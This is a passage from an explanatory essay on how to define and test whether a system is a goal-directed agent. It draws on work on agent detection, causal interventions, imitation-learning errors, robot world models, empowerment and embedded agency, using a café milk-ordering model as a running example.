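In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device hypothesis had the lower, and therefore better, score (64.5 against 92.1 for the agent hypothesis), so the observer would have called the triangle a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis scored 30.3 and won easily. The triangle's behaviour was the same in both analyses, but the observer considered a wider range of goals in the second.

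### Blocking the path

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it can lead us to mistake an accident for a purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

A small grid shows the problem and a way to deal with it. The grid has three rows and five columns, with a robot at the left end of the middle row, facing right, and a balloon at the right end. The robot could be one of two kinds. The seeker looks at the grid and takes a shortest route to the balloon, while the routine always moves right. Either one reaches the balloon in four moves.

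The formulas of Orseau and colleagues give the same result for both robots if this balloon is the only possible goal. The agent hypothesis assigns their moves a probability of 1/5, the average of (1 − ε)^4 over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The device hypothesis assigns them 1/80, because it spreads its probability over every way a device might react to an empty cell or a balloon. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 16/17, or 94 per cent, even for the robot that can only move right.

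With a block in the central cell, the seeker reaches the balloon in six steps by going right, up, right three times and down. In the same six steps, the routine moves right once and then pushes against the block five times.

| Robot | Probability of an agent, path open | Probability of an agent, path blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 94% | 95% |
| Routine | 94% | 5% |

With the path blocked, the seeker's moves have a probability of 1/84 under the agent hypothesis and 1/1,600 under the device hypothesis. The routine's moves have probabilities of 1/4,032 and 1/224, respectively.

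A better routine could pass this test. If its program were "move right, and go around anything in the way", it would reach the balloon despite the block. It would fail if the balloon were moved to the top left corner, because it would still go right. Each change rules out some routines, and to find out what a system is aiming at, a person has to choose changes that affect the suspected goal.

Kenton and colleagues build this idea into their definition. An agent, they propose, is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is then

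Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap and it should go left. It should also go left if q stays at 0.9 and the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slip to the right. In the causal diagram, ordinary variables stand for the mouse's decision, its position and whether it gets the cheese. *Mechanism variables* stand for the mouse's decision rule and for p and q. An arrow from p or q to the decision rule means that changing p or q changes the rule, and the algorithm uses such arrows to identify decisions and the goals they serve.

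The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. It may learn over many trials that the cheese has moved, and the experimenter then measures the rule it settles on. If someone secretly moves the cheese once and the mouse goes to the usual side, that isn't evidence against its having a goal. The seeker in the grid would also have bumped into the block if it hadn't been able to see it.

Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues likewise argue that for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no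 longer adapts.

Fixed weights don't settle whether a language model is pursuing a goal, because its actions still depend on the history. Suppose the dairy announces that from now on "1" will mean a crate of ten cartons. If the model changes its order from "20" to "2", it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. The owner can test whether it would. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of *functional agency* on the same idea, and separates it from any claim about conscious experience.

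Matt MacDermott and colleagues point out a weakness of the causal test in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and the same situation can be modelled with or without mechanism variables. Their algorithm finds an agent in one model and none in the other. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how well a supposed goal predicts the system's actions. They assume that the system achieves a certain level of utility and is otherwise as random as possible, which is why they call the measure *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. For a single decision, this gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a larger β means a stronger tendency to choose the better action. With k available actions, the score is

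maximum over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(action) − log₂(1/k)]

The score is the improvement over guessing at random, measured in bits. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. It scores 1 bit if it always goes to the cheese, 0.28 bits if it goes there 80 per cent of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random.

The measure needs a varied environment too. When the path is open, the seeker and the routine both get the highest possible score, 2 bits per move, for the goal of reaching the balloon. The measure also needs a sensible utility function, because any agent that never acts randomly gets the highest score for a utility function constructed from its own behaviour.

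### The environment and the frame

All of these tests apply to a system in a particular environment. One forum commenter argued that being an agent is therefore a relation between a program and its surroundings, not a property of the program alone. The commenter wrote that if someone connected AlphaGo's inputs and outputs to a chess board, it would stop being formidable until somebody retrained it. The commenter also expected to lose most of their own agency if put into outer space without a suit.

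These two examples differ. A person outside an airlock would struggle to get back in, and "wants to get back in" would predict their movements well until they lost consciousness. They have a goal and fail to reach it, much like a slower version of the triangle that needed 66 steps. AlphaGo chooses one of 361 points on a Go board, so whoever connected it to chess would have to decide which point stands for which chess move. Its moves would have no systematic relation to checkmate, so "wants to win at chess" would not help predict them.

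This matters for the sufficiency claim because being goal-directed in one environment doesn't show whether a model will be goal-directed in a new one. A model that pursues goals competently when it writes code may still be in AlphaGo's position when someone connects it to a milk shelf, or it may be more like a new employee, who is clumsy at first but aims at the right thing from the first day.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They discuss four properties that people expect of agents: a boundary with the environment, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting. Choosing a different boundary can change the answer, and so can choosing different causal variables, as with the thermostat and its designers. Attributing a goal requires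 a rule that excludes utility functions like the one constructed from f. Whether something adapts also depends on what the observer compares. The thermostat that learns from cold nights changes its behaviour at a given temperature, but not its function over whole histories.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but their physical analogy suggests that a system can still be an agent relative to a given set of commitments. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the seat and 200 kilometres per hour relative to the platform, and both are facts. Similarly, once the café owner has specified the shelf, the target and the disturbances that matter, it is a fact whether the system keeps the shelf stocked.

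### Whether the inside matters

All the tests so far concern what a system does or would do. Hong Yu Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), calls this the behavioural approach and compares it to a field biologist studying an unknown species. In the alternative, architectural approach, researchers start from clear cases of agents and investigate what internal organisation enables them to act, as a physiologist would. Wong notes that most philosophers and scientists who study action take the architectural approach by default. Physiologists, for example, distinguish a flexible action of the whole organism from an inflexible reflex, and a deliberate kick from the leg's jerk when a doctor taps the knee.

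In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the lookup program loses to almost anyone. Intuitively, only the searching program was trying to win.

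However, the example doesn't show that a system's internal workings matter in their own right. The searching program and the table have different agent functions, because only the program receives the rules as part of its input. Ordinary games are too small a sample to reveal this difference. Testing whether the internal workings matter would require a table that also has the right entry for every change of rules.

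Ned Block described a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. When a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass Alan Turing's test for intelligence, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and all the intelligence on display belonged to the programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

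One reply is that such a table would be far too large to exist. Block anticipated this and answered that his argument concerns what the word "intelligent" means, for which an imaginary case is enough. But the table's size still matters when the question is about machines that people might build, because any physical system that behaves well over so many histories must produce its actions in some more compact way.

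Another reply accepts Block's view that the machine's intelligence comes from its programmers. They considered what each line would lead to, just as the thermostat's designers considered what heating would do, so the machine and its programmers together form an agent. Even then, calling the machine mindless doesn't help someone who has to deal with it. If it writes to the dairy for the café, the dairy receives the same orders that an intelligent correspondent would have sent.

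Jonathan Richens and colleagues have proved that behaviour alone can imply something about what a system contains. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), they consider an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully. The agent has at least two actions, their effects have fixed probabilities, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n successive subgoals, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. For every one of these goals, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and see its choices can recover an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

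√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.04. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals.

The proof works by inferring probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often the dairy's van arrives on time. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways: press a red button and then place 100 orders of which at most 50 arrive on time, or press a green button and then place 100 orders of which more than 50 do. A competent agent presses the button for the more probable result. We repeat this with 51, 52 and so on. If the agent switches from green to red at about 90, the van must be on time about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that pursues only immediate goals never has to make such a choice, and Richens and colleagues show that its behaviour need not reveal these probabilities.

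The result implies that no set of reactions can make a system competent at many long tasks unless its mapping contains knowledge of how the world works. But the theorem doesn't require a separate component that represents the world, or any process that consults one. Block's table would satisfy it too, if the programmers extended it to cover all the goals. The theorem also doesn't apply to a real café, because the webcam doesn't show everything, suppliers change their habits, and a bankrupt owner can't return to Thursday's bank balance.

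### Self-maintenance and social standing

Some philosophers and biologists think these tests leave out what matters most. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argued in *Defining Agency* (2009) that an agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by its own norms. In their view, these norms come from the agent's need to keep itself going. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has such a norm, because it will die without sugar. A thermostat does not, because the temperature it maintains is good or bad only for the people in the room.

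The 2025 essay arguing that language models have no stake in their own survival makes a similar argument in terms of prediction. When a person's blood pressure rises above the range the brain expects, the body relaxes the blood vessels until the pressure is back in range, rather than revising the expectation. An amoeba regulates its internal state in a comparable way without a brain. A language model has no such variables to keep in range, and its mistakes don't threaten its existence, so on this view it cannot want anything. The essay concedes that errors have something like consequences during training, since they change the weights, but these end once the model is in use.

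An obvious reply is that the agent function is the same whether or not the model has anything to lose. If the café model orders the right amount of milk, adapts to the festival and finds another supplier during a strike, the shelf is full in either case. The essay partly accepts this, since it expects imitations of agency to be good enough for many uses. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger also protects a variable that its own operation depends on. The objection that engineers gave it this norm concerns the norm's origin, which doesn't affect whether the robot cleans the floor.

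The objection would be stronger if it were a prediction that systems without needs of their own will give up too early, or fail to notice when something unexpected requires action. The owner could check for these failures. But the results would be evidence about particular systems, and a system that showed neither failure would not have to be alive to count as pursuing a goal.

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social situations, not a property of the system. Some languages, including Samoan, can mark this attribution in their grammar, so that "the boy" takes a different form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In one study they cite, some people treated a chatbot as an agent and others did not. They therefore think it makes no sense to describe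 AI systems as having more and more agency. They also warn that such talk is convenient for companies because it can shift the blame for harm from the developer to the model.

Orseau and colleagues also treat agency as relative to the observer, but they fix the observer's assumptions and calculate a number. Timaite and Castelle deny that agency can be quantified. As before, this disagreement doesn't affect what a system can do, because its behaviour and effects are the same either way. If the model orders four hundred cartons, four hundred cartons arrive whether a court regards it as an agent or as its owner's tool, though the court's view decides who pays for them.

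Social standing can still affect what a model can accomplish. If a dairy refuses orders from software, the model can no longer order from it, and if a barista ignores the model's messages, they are useless. In both cases the model's agent function stays the same, but people's decisions about how to treat the model have changed its environment.

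## Why a closed loop differs from a passive feed

If everyone ignores the café model's orders and messages, it has only a passive feed of the milk shelf. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that put kittens in a similar position.

### Two kittens with one view

Held and Hein studied ten pairs of kittens. They kept eight pairs in the dark until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had seen light earlier, but in holders that kept them from walking. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lit cylinder with striped walls. One kitten walked around a central post in a harness. The other sat in a small gondola, which bars and chains moved whenever the walking kitten moved. Both kittens saw roughly the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten caused the changes. They spent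 the rest of the day in darkness with their mothers and littermates, where both could walk, so the passive kitten practiced walking and seeing, but never at the same time.

One test used a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. Pairs had typically spent about thirty hours in the cylinder before the test. Every active kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of its trials, while the passive kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. The passive kittens also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they weren't blind.

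After two days of walking freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed both tests. This result can support either side, because the missing experience mattered but took very little time to supply once the kittens could move and see at once. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that attention could substitute for self-produced movement, since kittens that stayed still but had something interesting to watch also learned to avoid the deep side. The kittens in the gondola may therefore have failed at first partly because they were bored.

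### What a recording leaves undecided

A case with two variables shows one reason a computer program, which can't get bored, would learn less from a passive feed. Suppose the café has a terrace with a heater, and the owner has recorded for a thousand evenings whether the heater was on and whether the terrace was busy. The terrace was busy on 400 of the 500 evenings with the heater on, and on 100 of the 500 with it off.

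Two different worlds would produce this record. In the first, warmth attracts customers. The staff switch the heater on at random on half of all evenings, and the terrace is busy on 80 per cent of the evenings when the heater is on and 20 per cent of the evenings when it is off. In the second, the heater has no effect on whether customers come. The terrace is busy on half of all evenings, and the staff switch the heater on for 80 per cent of the busy evenings and 20 per cent of the quiet ones.

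| | Warmth attracts customers | Staff respond to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded evenings with the heater on | 80% busy | 80% busy |
| Recorded evenings with the heater off | 20% busy | 20% busy |
| Owner switches it on regardless | 80% busy | 50% busy |
| Owner leaves it off regardless | 20% busy | 50% busy |

Recording more evenings in the same way, however many, would not help the owner tell the two worlds apart. More detailed records might, for example if they showed customers sitting down before the heater came on. But if the staff read the booking list in the afternoon and heat the terrace in advance, the heater comes on before the customers arrive in both worlds. The owner can settle the question by flipping a coin each evening for a few weeks and setting the heater accordingly, because the result of the flip does not depend on bookings.

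Setting a variable from outside in this way is called an *intervention*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(busy | on) for the share of busy evenings among those when the heater happened to be on, and P(busy | do(on)) for the share if someone switches it on regardless. He distinguishes three levels of questions: what one sees, what would happen if one did something, and what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

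The causal hierarchy theorem, by Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, states that these levels are distinct in almost every possible causal system. Complete knowledge of what happens when nobody interferes leaves open what would happen if somebody did, and complete knowledge of the effects of every intervention leaves open some questions about what would have happened in particular cases. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a system chosen at random has zero probability of being one.

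The theorem is about what follows from data alone. If the owner knows that the staff looked only at the booking list, and the list is in the record, the owner can calculate the heater's effect without an experiment by comparing evenings with equal numbers of bookings. The theorem also doesn't require the learner to intervene itself. A closed loop gives a system a supply of interventions, but a recording can contain them too, and a log of somebody else's coin flips is just as informative as one's own.

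### Mistakes that lead somewhere unfamiliar

A program that learns to act by imitating recordings also has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose it learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. It makes few mistakes when the view resembles those in the recordings. But after one small mistake, the car is closer to the edge of the road than the driver ever was, and the program has no example of what to do there. This makes another mistake more likely, which takes the car even further from anything in the recordings.

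Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected number of errors from plain imitation can grow in proportion to εT², where ε is the probability of a mistake at each step in situations like the recorded ones and T is the number of steps in the task. The square arises because early mistakes can lead to later ones. In a simple bad case, the program gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that this has happened by step t is about tε, and adding these chances from 1 to T gives about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the average number of wrong steps, from about 5 to about 19.

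In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy that lets the program drive during training. An expert looks at the situations the program reached and gives the correct action for each. The program trains on these corrections together with the old recordings, then drives again and receives new corrections. The number of wrong steps then grows in proportion to T, provided that one wrong step does only limited damage if the expert takes over afterwards. In the example, that would be about 0.1 wrong steps in 100 and 0.2 in 200.

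Ross and his co-authors tested interactive correction on a racing game, Super Tux Kart. Additional laps by a human driver hardly improved the imitating program, because the laps were all alike and a competent driver didn't make the program's mistakes, so the laps never showed how to recover from them. After fifteen rounds of interactive correction, the program stopped falling off the track. Similarly, the café's records include no morning with four hundred cartons in the storeroom, because the owner never ordered that many.

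Engineers can sometimes add the missing situations without a live loop. In 2016, a team at Nvidia working on a self-driving car mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the main one and paired their images with steering that would bring the car back to the centre. This works for mistakes that somebody has anticipated. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024) also showed that the quadratic growth can be avoided. If a program learns to imitate using the same measure of error as language models, and the total reward has a fixed limit, the number of recordings it needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. Their result assumes that the expert's behaviour is simple enough to learn from those recordings. Interactive correction also has a limit, because the expert's later advice can't undo an irreparable mistake.

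### Taking one's own action as evidence

A program can imitate the recordings perfectly and still act badly. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explained why in a 2021 paper on delusions in sequence models, which are programs that, like language models, predict what comes next in a sequence.

Suppose the café can order from two dairies, North and South. Each morning exactly one of them has milk, with equal probability. The owner always phones before ordering to find out which one, but the record doesn't include these calls. The dairy with milk confirms an order 80 per cent of the time, and the dairy without milk never does. When no confirmation comes, the owner orders again from the same dairy, because she knows it has milk.

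A model learns to continue these records and then takes over the ordering. It has not phoned anyone, so it picks a dairy at random, as its training implies it should, since the owner chose each dairy half the time. Say it picks North, and no confirmation arrives. The probability that North has milk is now

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

The model should try South. But in every record that begins with an order to North and no confirmation, the next entry is another order to North, so the model keeps ordering from North as long as no confirmation comes. In the records, an order to North was proof that North had milk, because someone who knew this had placed it. The model chose North at random, but it continues as if its own order were the same kind of proof.

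The solution is to treat one's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about the dairies, and to update only on the responses to them. Training can achieve this if the expert comments on the model's own attempts. When the model tried North and got no confirmation, South had the milk on five mornings out of six, and on those five the owner would tell it to try South. A model trained on her comments learns to switch with a probability of 5/6, which matches the calculation above. Ross and his co-authors proposed the same procedure for a different problem.

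Similarly, people who write a date usually have grounds for it, so a language model trained on their text may write a wrong date and then continue as if it were right. This failure is probably weaker in current systems, because their developers also train them by reinforcement learning on histories that contain the model's own actions. Still, the example shows that missing information in the record can look like stubbornness in the program, and that a larger archive of the owner's mornings would only increase the model's confidence in its mistake.

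### Learning from other people's experiments

A program can learn more from recorded interventions than their particular results. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained a program purely by imitation on recordings of an expert experimenting on systems with unknown causal links. The expert changed variables to see their effects, then used what it had found to push one variable as high as possible. The researchers then tested the program on systems with causal links they had kept out of the recordings. It ran its own experiments and used the results correctly. In a related test, a language model given a few worked examples with explanations could also experiment and generalise.

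The program had learned how to experiment from recordings. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't forbid this, because the recordings contained interventions. Text also describes many interventions, in everything from laboratory reports to complaints about a recipe that failed with different flour. A model that has read enough accounts of shopkeepers testing their heaters might know to flip a coin. But when the program met a new system, it still had to act on that system in a closed loop to find out which links it had, even though it already knew how to experiment.

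This partly answers an argument the writer Sarah Constantin made in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023). She argued that an agent needs causal and counterfactual reasoning to work out the consequences of its actions, and that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently. She also expected little investment in robots, which could let a machine learn causes by intervening. One reader replied that a machine could intervene cheaply in video games. Another doubted that people have an innate grasp of causation, citing a baseball player who wears odd socks because he once played well in them. A third answered that nobody looking at trees in the wind thinks the swaying causes the wind.

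In a later post, *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdrew much of this. She no longer doubts that the industry will eventually build minds that are intelligent in every sense that people are. Her reasons mostly concern money and people. She had thought that robots trained with AI made no business sense, but investors then put $675 million into one company, Figure AI. She had also assumed that researchers with unorthodox ideas would not find funding, but they did. These developments make it more likely that somebody will turn this conceptual barrier into an engineering one, though they don't refute her point about causation.

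Constantin still thinks that mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it. She predicts, for instance, that no drug will enter clinical trials without a laboratory test on cells or molecules before the animal tests, because papers and manuals don't contain enough of the relevant information to get a drug right the first time. She also still thinks that humans and other mammals have something special about their goal-seeking that the models of the time lacked, although she says she doesn't fully understand what it is.

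### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

How much interaction a system needs is partly an empirical question, and robotics offers some evidence. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. Given clips with parts missing, the network learned to predict a compressed description of those parts. The system follows the design that Mumford hoped might suit planning.

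The resulting model could anticipate what a person in a kitchen would do next, but its predictions did not account for what a robot might do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the video network and trained a second, smaller one on under 62 hours of robot arm recordings that paired each frame with the arm's position. As in LeCun's design, this network predicts the result of each movement, and the robot searches for movements whose predicted result matches a picture of the goal. It carries out only the first step of the best plan, then looks again and replans.

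They tested it in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot behaviour.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
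| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

There was about 16,000 times as much video as robot data, so most of what the system learned about scenes came from a passive feed. This is strong evidence against the idea that an agent has to learn everything by acting. Even the 62 hours of robot data were recordings of arms that people had steered by remote control. They were useful because they included the movements and the cameras showed most of what the operators were reacting to, whereas the café's record omitted the phone calls. The loop closed only when the robot was working and could correct its errors by replanning after every step.

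The tasks were also narrow. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two pictures of intermediate stages along with the goal, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues report that the model's predictions get worse the further ahead they extend, so errors compound during planning as well as in the world.

Later work has tried to do without the action labels. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,000 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. They found that training a model only to predict the next frames taught it some physics, but the model then responded poorly to a robot's commands. They therefore used a network that compresses the difference between two successive frames into a short code, which stands in for the unrecorded action. In first-person video, this code mostly captures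 what the person's body did. But the code is still a guess based on the outcome, and the model still needs some recordings from the particular robot to learn what that robot's commands do.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,692 hours of robot recordings with actions for *RoboJEPA*, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2 used, from twelve kinds of robot. Abilities appeared in a regular order as they used more computing power for training. In simulation, models first learned to control the arm, then to move while holding an object, then to reach around an obstacle, and last to push an object towards a target. On a real arm that received only a picture of the final state, the largest model grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent and completed pick-and-place in 27 per cent. V-JEPA 2 had a higher pick-and-place figure, but it also received pictures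 of the intermediate steps, so the difference doesn't show that the new system is worse.

Compounding error also affected their models. When they trained the models on only two steps of the models' own predictions, larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. Training on ten steps largely fixed this. As in the remedy of Ross and his co-authors, the model practises in situations produced by its own mistakes, but here the situations are imaginary and the correct answers come from recordings.

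*What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) measures what more recordings add. The researchers trained models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of first-person video with tracked hand and arm movements. Given one frame and the movements that followed, a model had to generate the next sixteen frames. The researchers scored the generated hands and objects separately against the real ones. Both improved with a hundred times more data, but the hands came close to their limit while the objects stayed far below it. In one example, the hands are almost exactly where they should be, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout.

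Drawing the person's skeleton onto the input images produced better hands after 1,000 hours of data than the ordinary method did after 30,000. For objects, only a change in training that put more weight on the ones people were handling raised the limit, and a large gap remained. Dong and colleagues conclude that progress will depend on how models are trained as well as on how much data they get. They did not test whether letting a model handle the paper itself would close the gap, so their result counts against relying on more recordings but doesn't show that a closed loop would solve the problem.

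### Choosing what to learn from

A system in a closed loop can also decide what to find out next. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the online writer Gwern, responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build AI systems as tools that work out a good action and show it to a person instead of carrying it out, as Google Maps does with routes. The essay objects on economic grounds that having a person approve each step slows everything down. It also argues that systems that choose their own actions will be better at learning, because some data are far more useful than others and these systems can seek them out.

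Choosing each question based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a wholesaler discounts orders above some threshold between 1 and 1,000 cartons, and will quote a price for any order size. A buyer who asks about 500, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range this way, finds the threshold in ten questions. A buyer who must fix ten evenly spaced questions in advance is left with about 90 possible thresholds. A buyer with only ten old quotes for random sizes is left with about 170 on average, and would need about 1,500 such quotes to find the threshold exactly. Gwern gives less tidy examples from statistics, such as medical trials that stop early once the answer is clear.

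The essay also offers what it calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can and sometimes more, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The essay acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when to hold back. A café model that experiments with the milk supply will let some milk go sour while it learns. A person can also choose the questions for a tool and pass it the answers, which gets the tool the same information more slowly.

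Many of the essay's examples use "action" broadly. A network that decides which part of an image to examine more closely counts as acting, even though it affects nothing outside itself. Such cases support the claim that choosing helps, but not that a system needs controls in the outside world. The essay's discussion of Google Maps is more relevant. Drivers follow the suggested routes, the traffic shifts, and the program's later data reflect its own advice. A system that only gives information can therefore be in a closed loop through the people who act on that information, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

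*Agency in Humans and AI* treats every action as an experiment the agent can learn from, because the outcome may contradict the expectation the agent acted on. The working paper cites AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's developers argued that it played better as they took away human input.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, extended this idea in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits and that future systems will learn mostly from their own interactions, over long periods and with rewards based on measurable results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated about a hundred million more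 by working with a proof-checking program.

AlphaProof had unusually good conditions because its checker is fast and never wrong, and it takes few resources to run. A café gets only one result a day, which arrives late and is partly due to the weather. Silver and Sutton suggest that rewards could come from measurements such as sales or a user's heart rate, with users' feedback determining which measurements count. This outlines an answer to the problem that nobody scores most of what happens in an office, but the designer still has to find measurements that don't reward the wrong thing.

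### Measuring influence in both directions

Whether a loop is closed is a matter of degree, and Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define two quantities that measure it. *Empowerment* is how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations. *Plasticity* is how much its observations can influence its later actions. Both use a measure of influence over time called directed information. For actions A and observations O over n steps, it is

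I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

Each term measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the next observation when the earlier observations are already known. Empowerment is the highest value that any of the available agents can reach in a given environment. Plasticity is the highest value over a given set of environments when actions and observations swap roles.

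The terrace example shows how empowerment differs from correlation. In both worlds, knowing from the owner's record whether the heater was on removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about whether the terrace was busy. If the owner instead sets the heater by coin flip, knowing the setting still removes 0.28 bits in the world where warmth attracts customers. In the other world it removes none, so the heater gives the owner no empowerment over the terrace.

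An environment is the same kind of function as an agent, with inputs and outputs swapped, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. A passive feed is an environment that ignores actions. It has zero plasticity, so every agent in it has zero empowerment, however capable the agent is. The kitten in the gondola could respond to what it saw, but it had almost no influence on what it would see next.

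Abel and colleagues also prove that the two quantities trade off against each other. Over the same stretch of time, their sum can't exceed a limit that depends on how many different actions and observations there are. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse always learns something from the light. At the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse has as much influence as it can have but learns nothing from the light that it didn't already know from its own action.

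They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. They acknowledge the odd consequence that every agent has zero plasticity in a completely deterministic environment, because its own past actions already determine everything it will observe. They suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory instead. The criterion is also very easy to meet in other environments, because it counts influence whether or not it serves any purpose. For example, a program would qualify if it rolled one die for every word in the latest social media post and ordered as many cartons of milk as the total rolled.

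## Where the agent's inputs and outputs end

Calculating empowerment or plasticity requires a list of the agent's possible actions and observations. That list depends on the agent's boundary, which the people who build or study a system usually draw to suit their own purposes. The agent can also have physical effects through channels that aren't on the list. If the café model runs on a computer in the storeroom, its orders reach the dairy through a listed channel, but the computer also warms the room, which makes the milk spoil sooner.

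### An agent outside its world

In one well-known theory this cannot happen. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its particular environment. At each step it sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. It takes into account every program that could be producing these observations and rewards in response to its actions, discards the programs that contradict the history, and weights the rest by length:

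weight of program q = 2^(−length of q in bits)

A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI then picks the action with the highest weighted average of total reward, assuming that it will also choose well later. No computer can compute this exactly, but the definition is precise enough to prove theorems about.

Hutter's definition specifies the input and output channels in advance, and nothing else passes between agent and environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Button presses go in and pixels come out. Alexei can work out where each press would lead without thinking about himself, because he isn't in the game. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than the world she has to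 model. She can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same material as everything around her.

AIXI's guarantees fail when its environment contains another AIXI. The proofs assume that some program could generate the environment, but no program can generate AIXI's behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first one considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. People had usually assumed without proof that this would fail, and the paper reports both positive and negative results. The variant reintroduces a problem from the example of the two dairies, where the model wrongly treated its own order as evidence about which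 dairy had milk.

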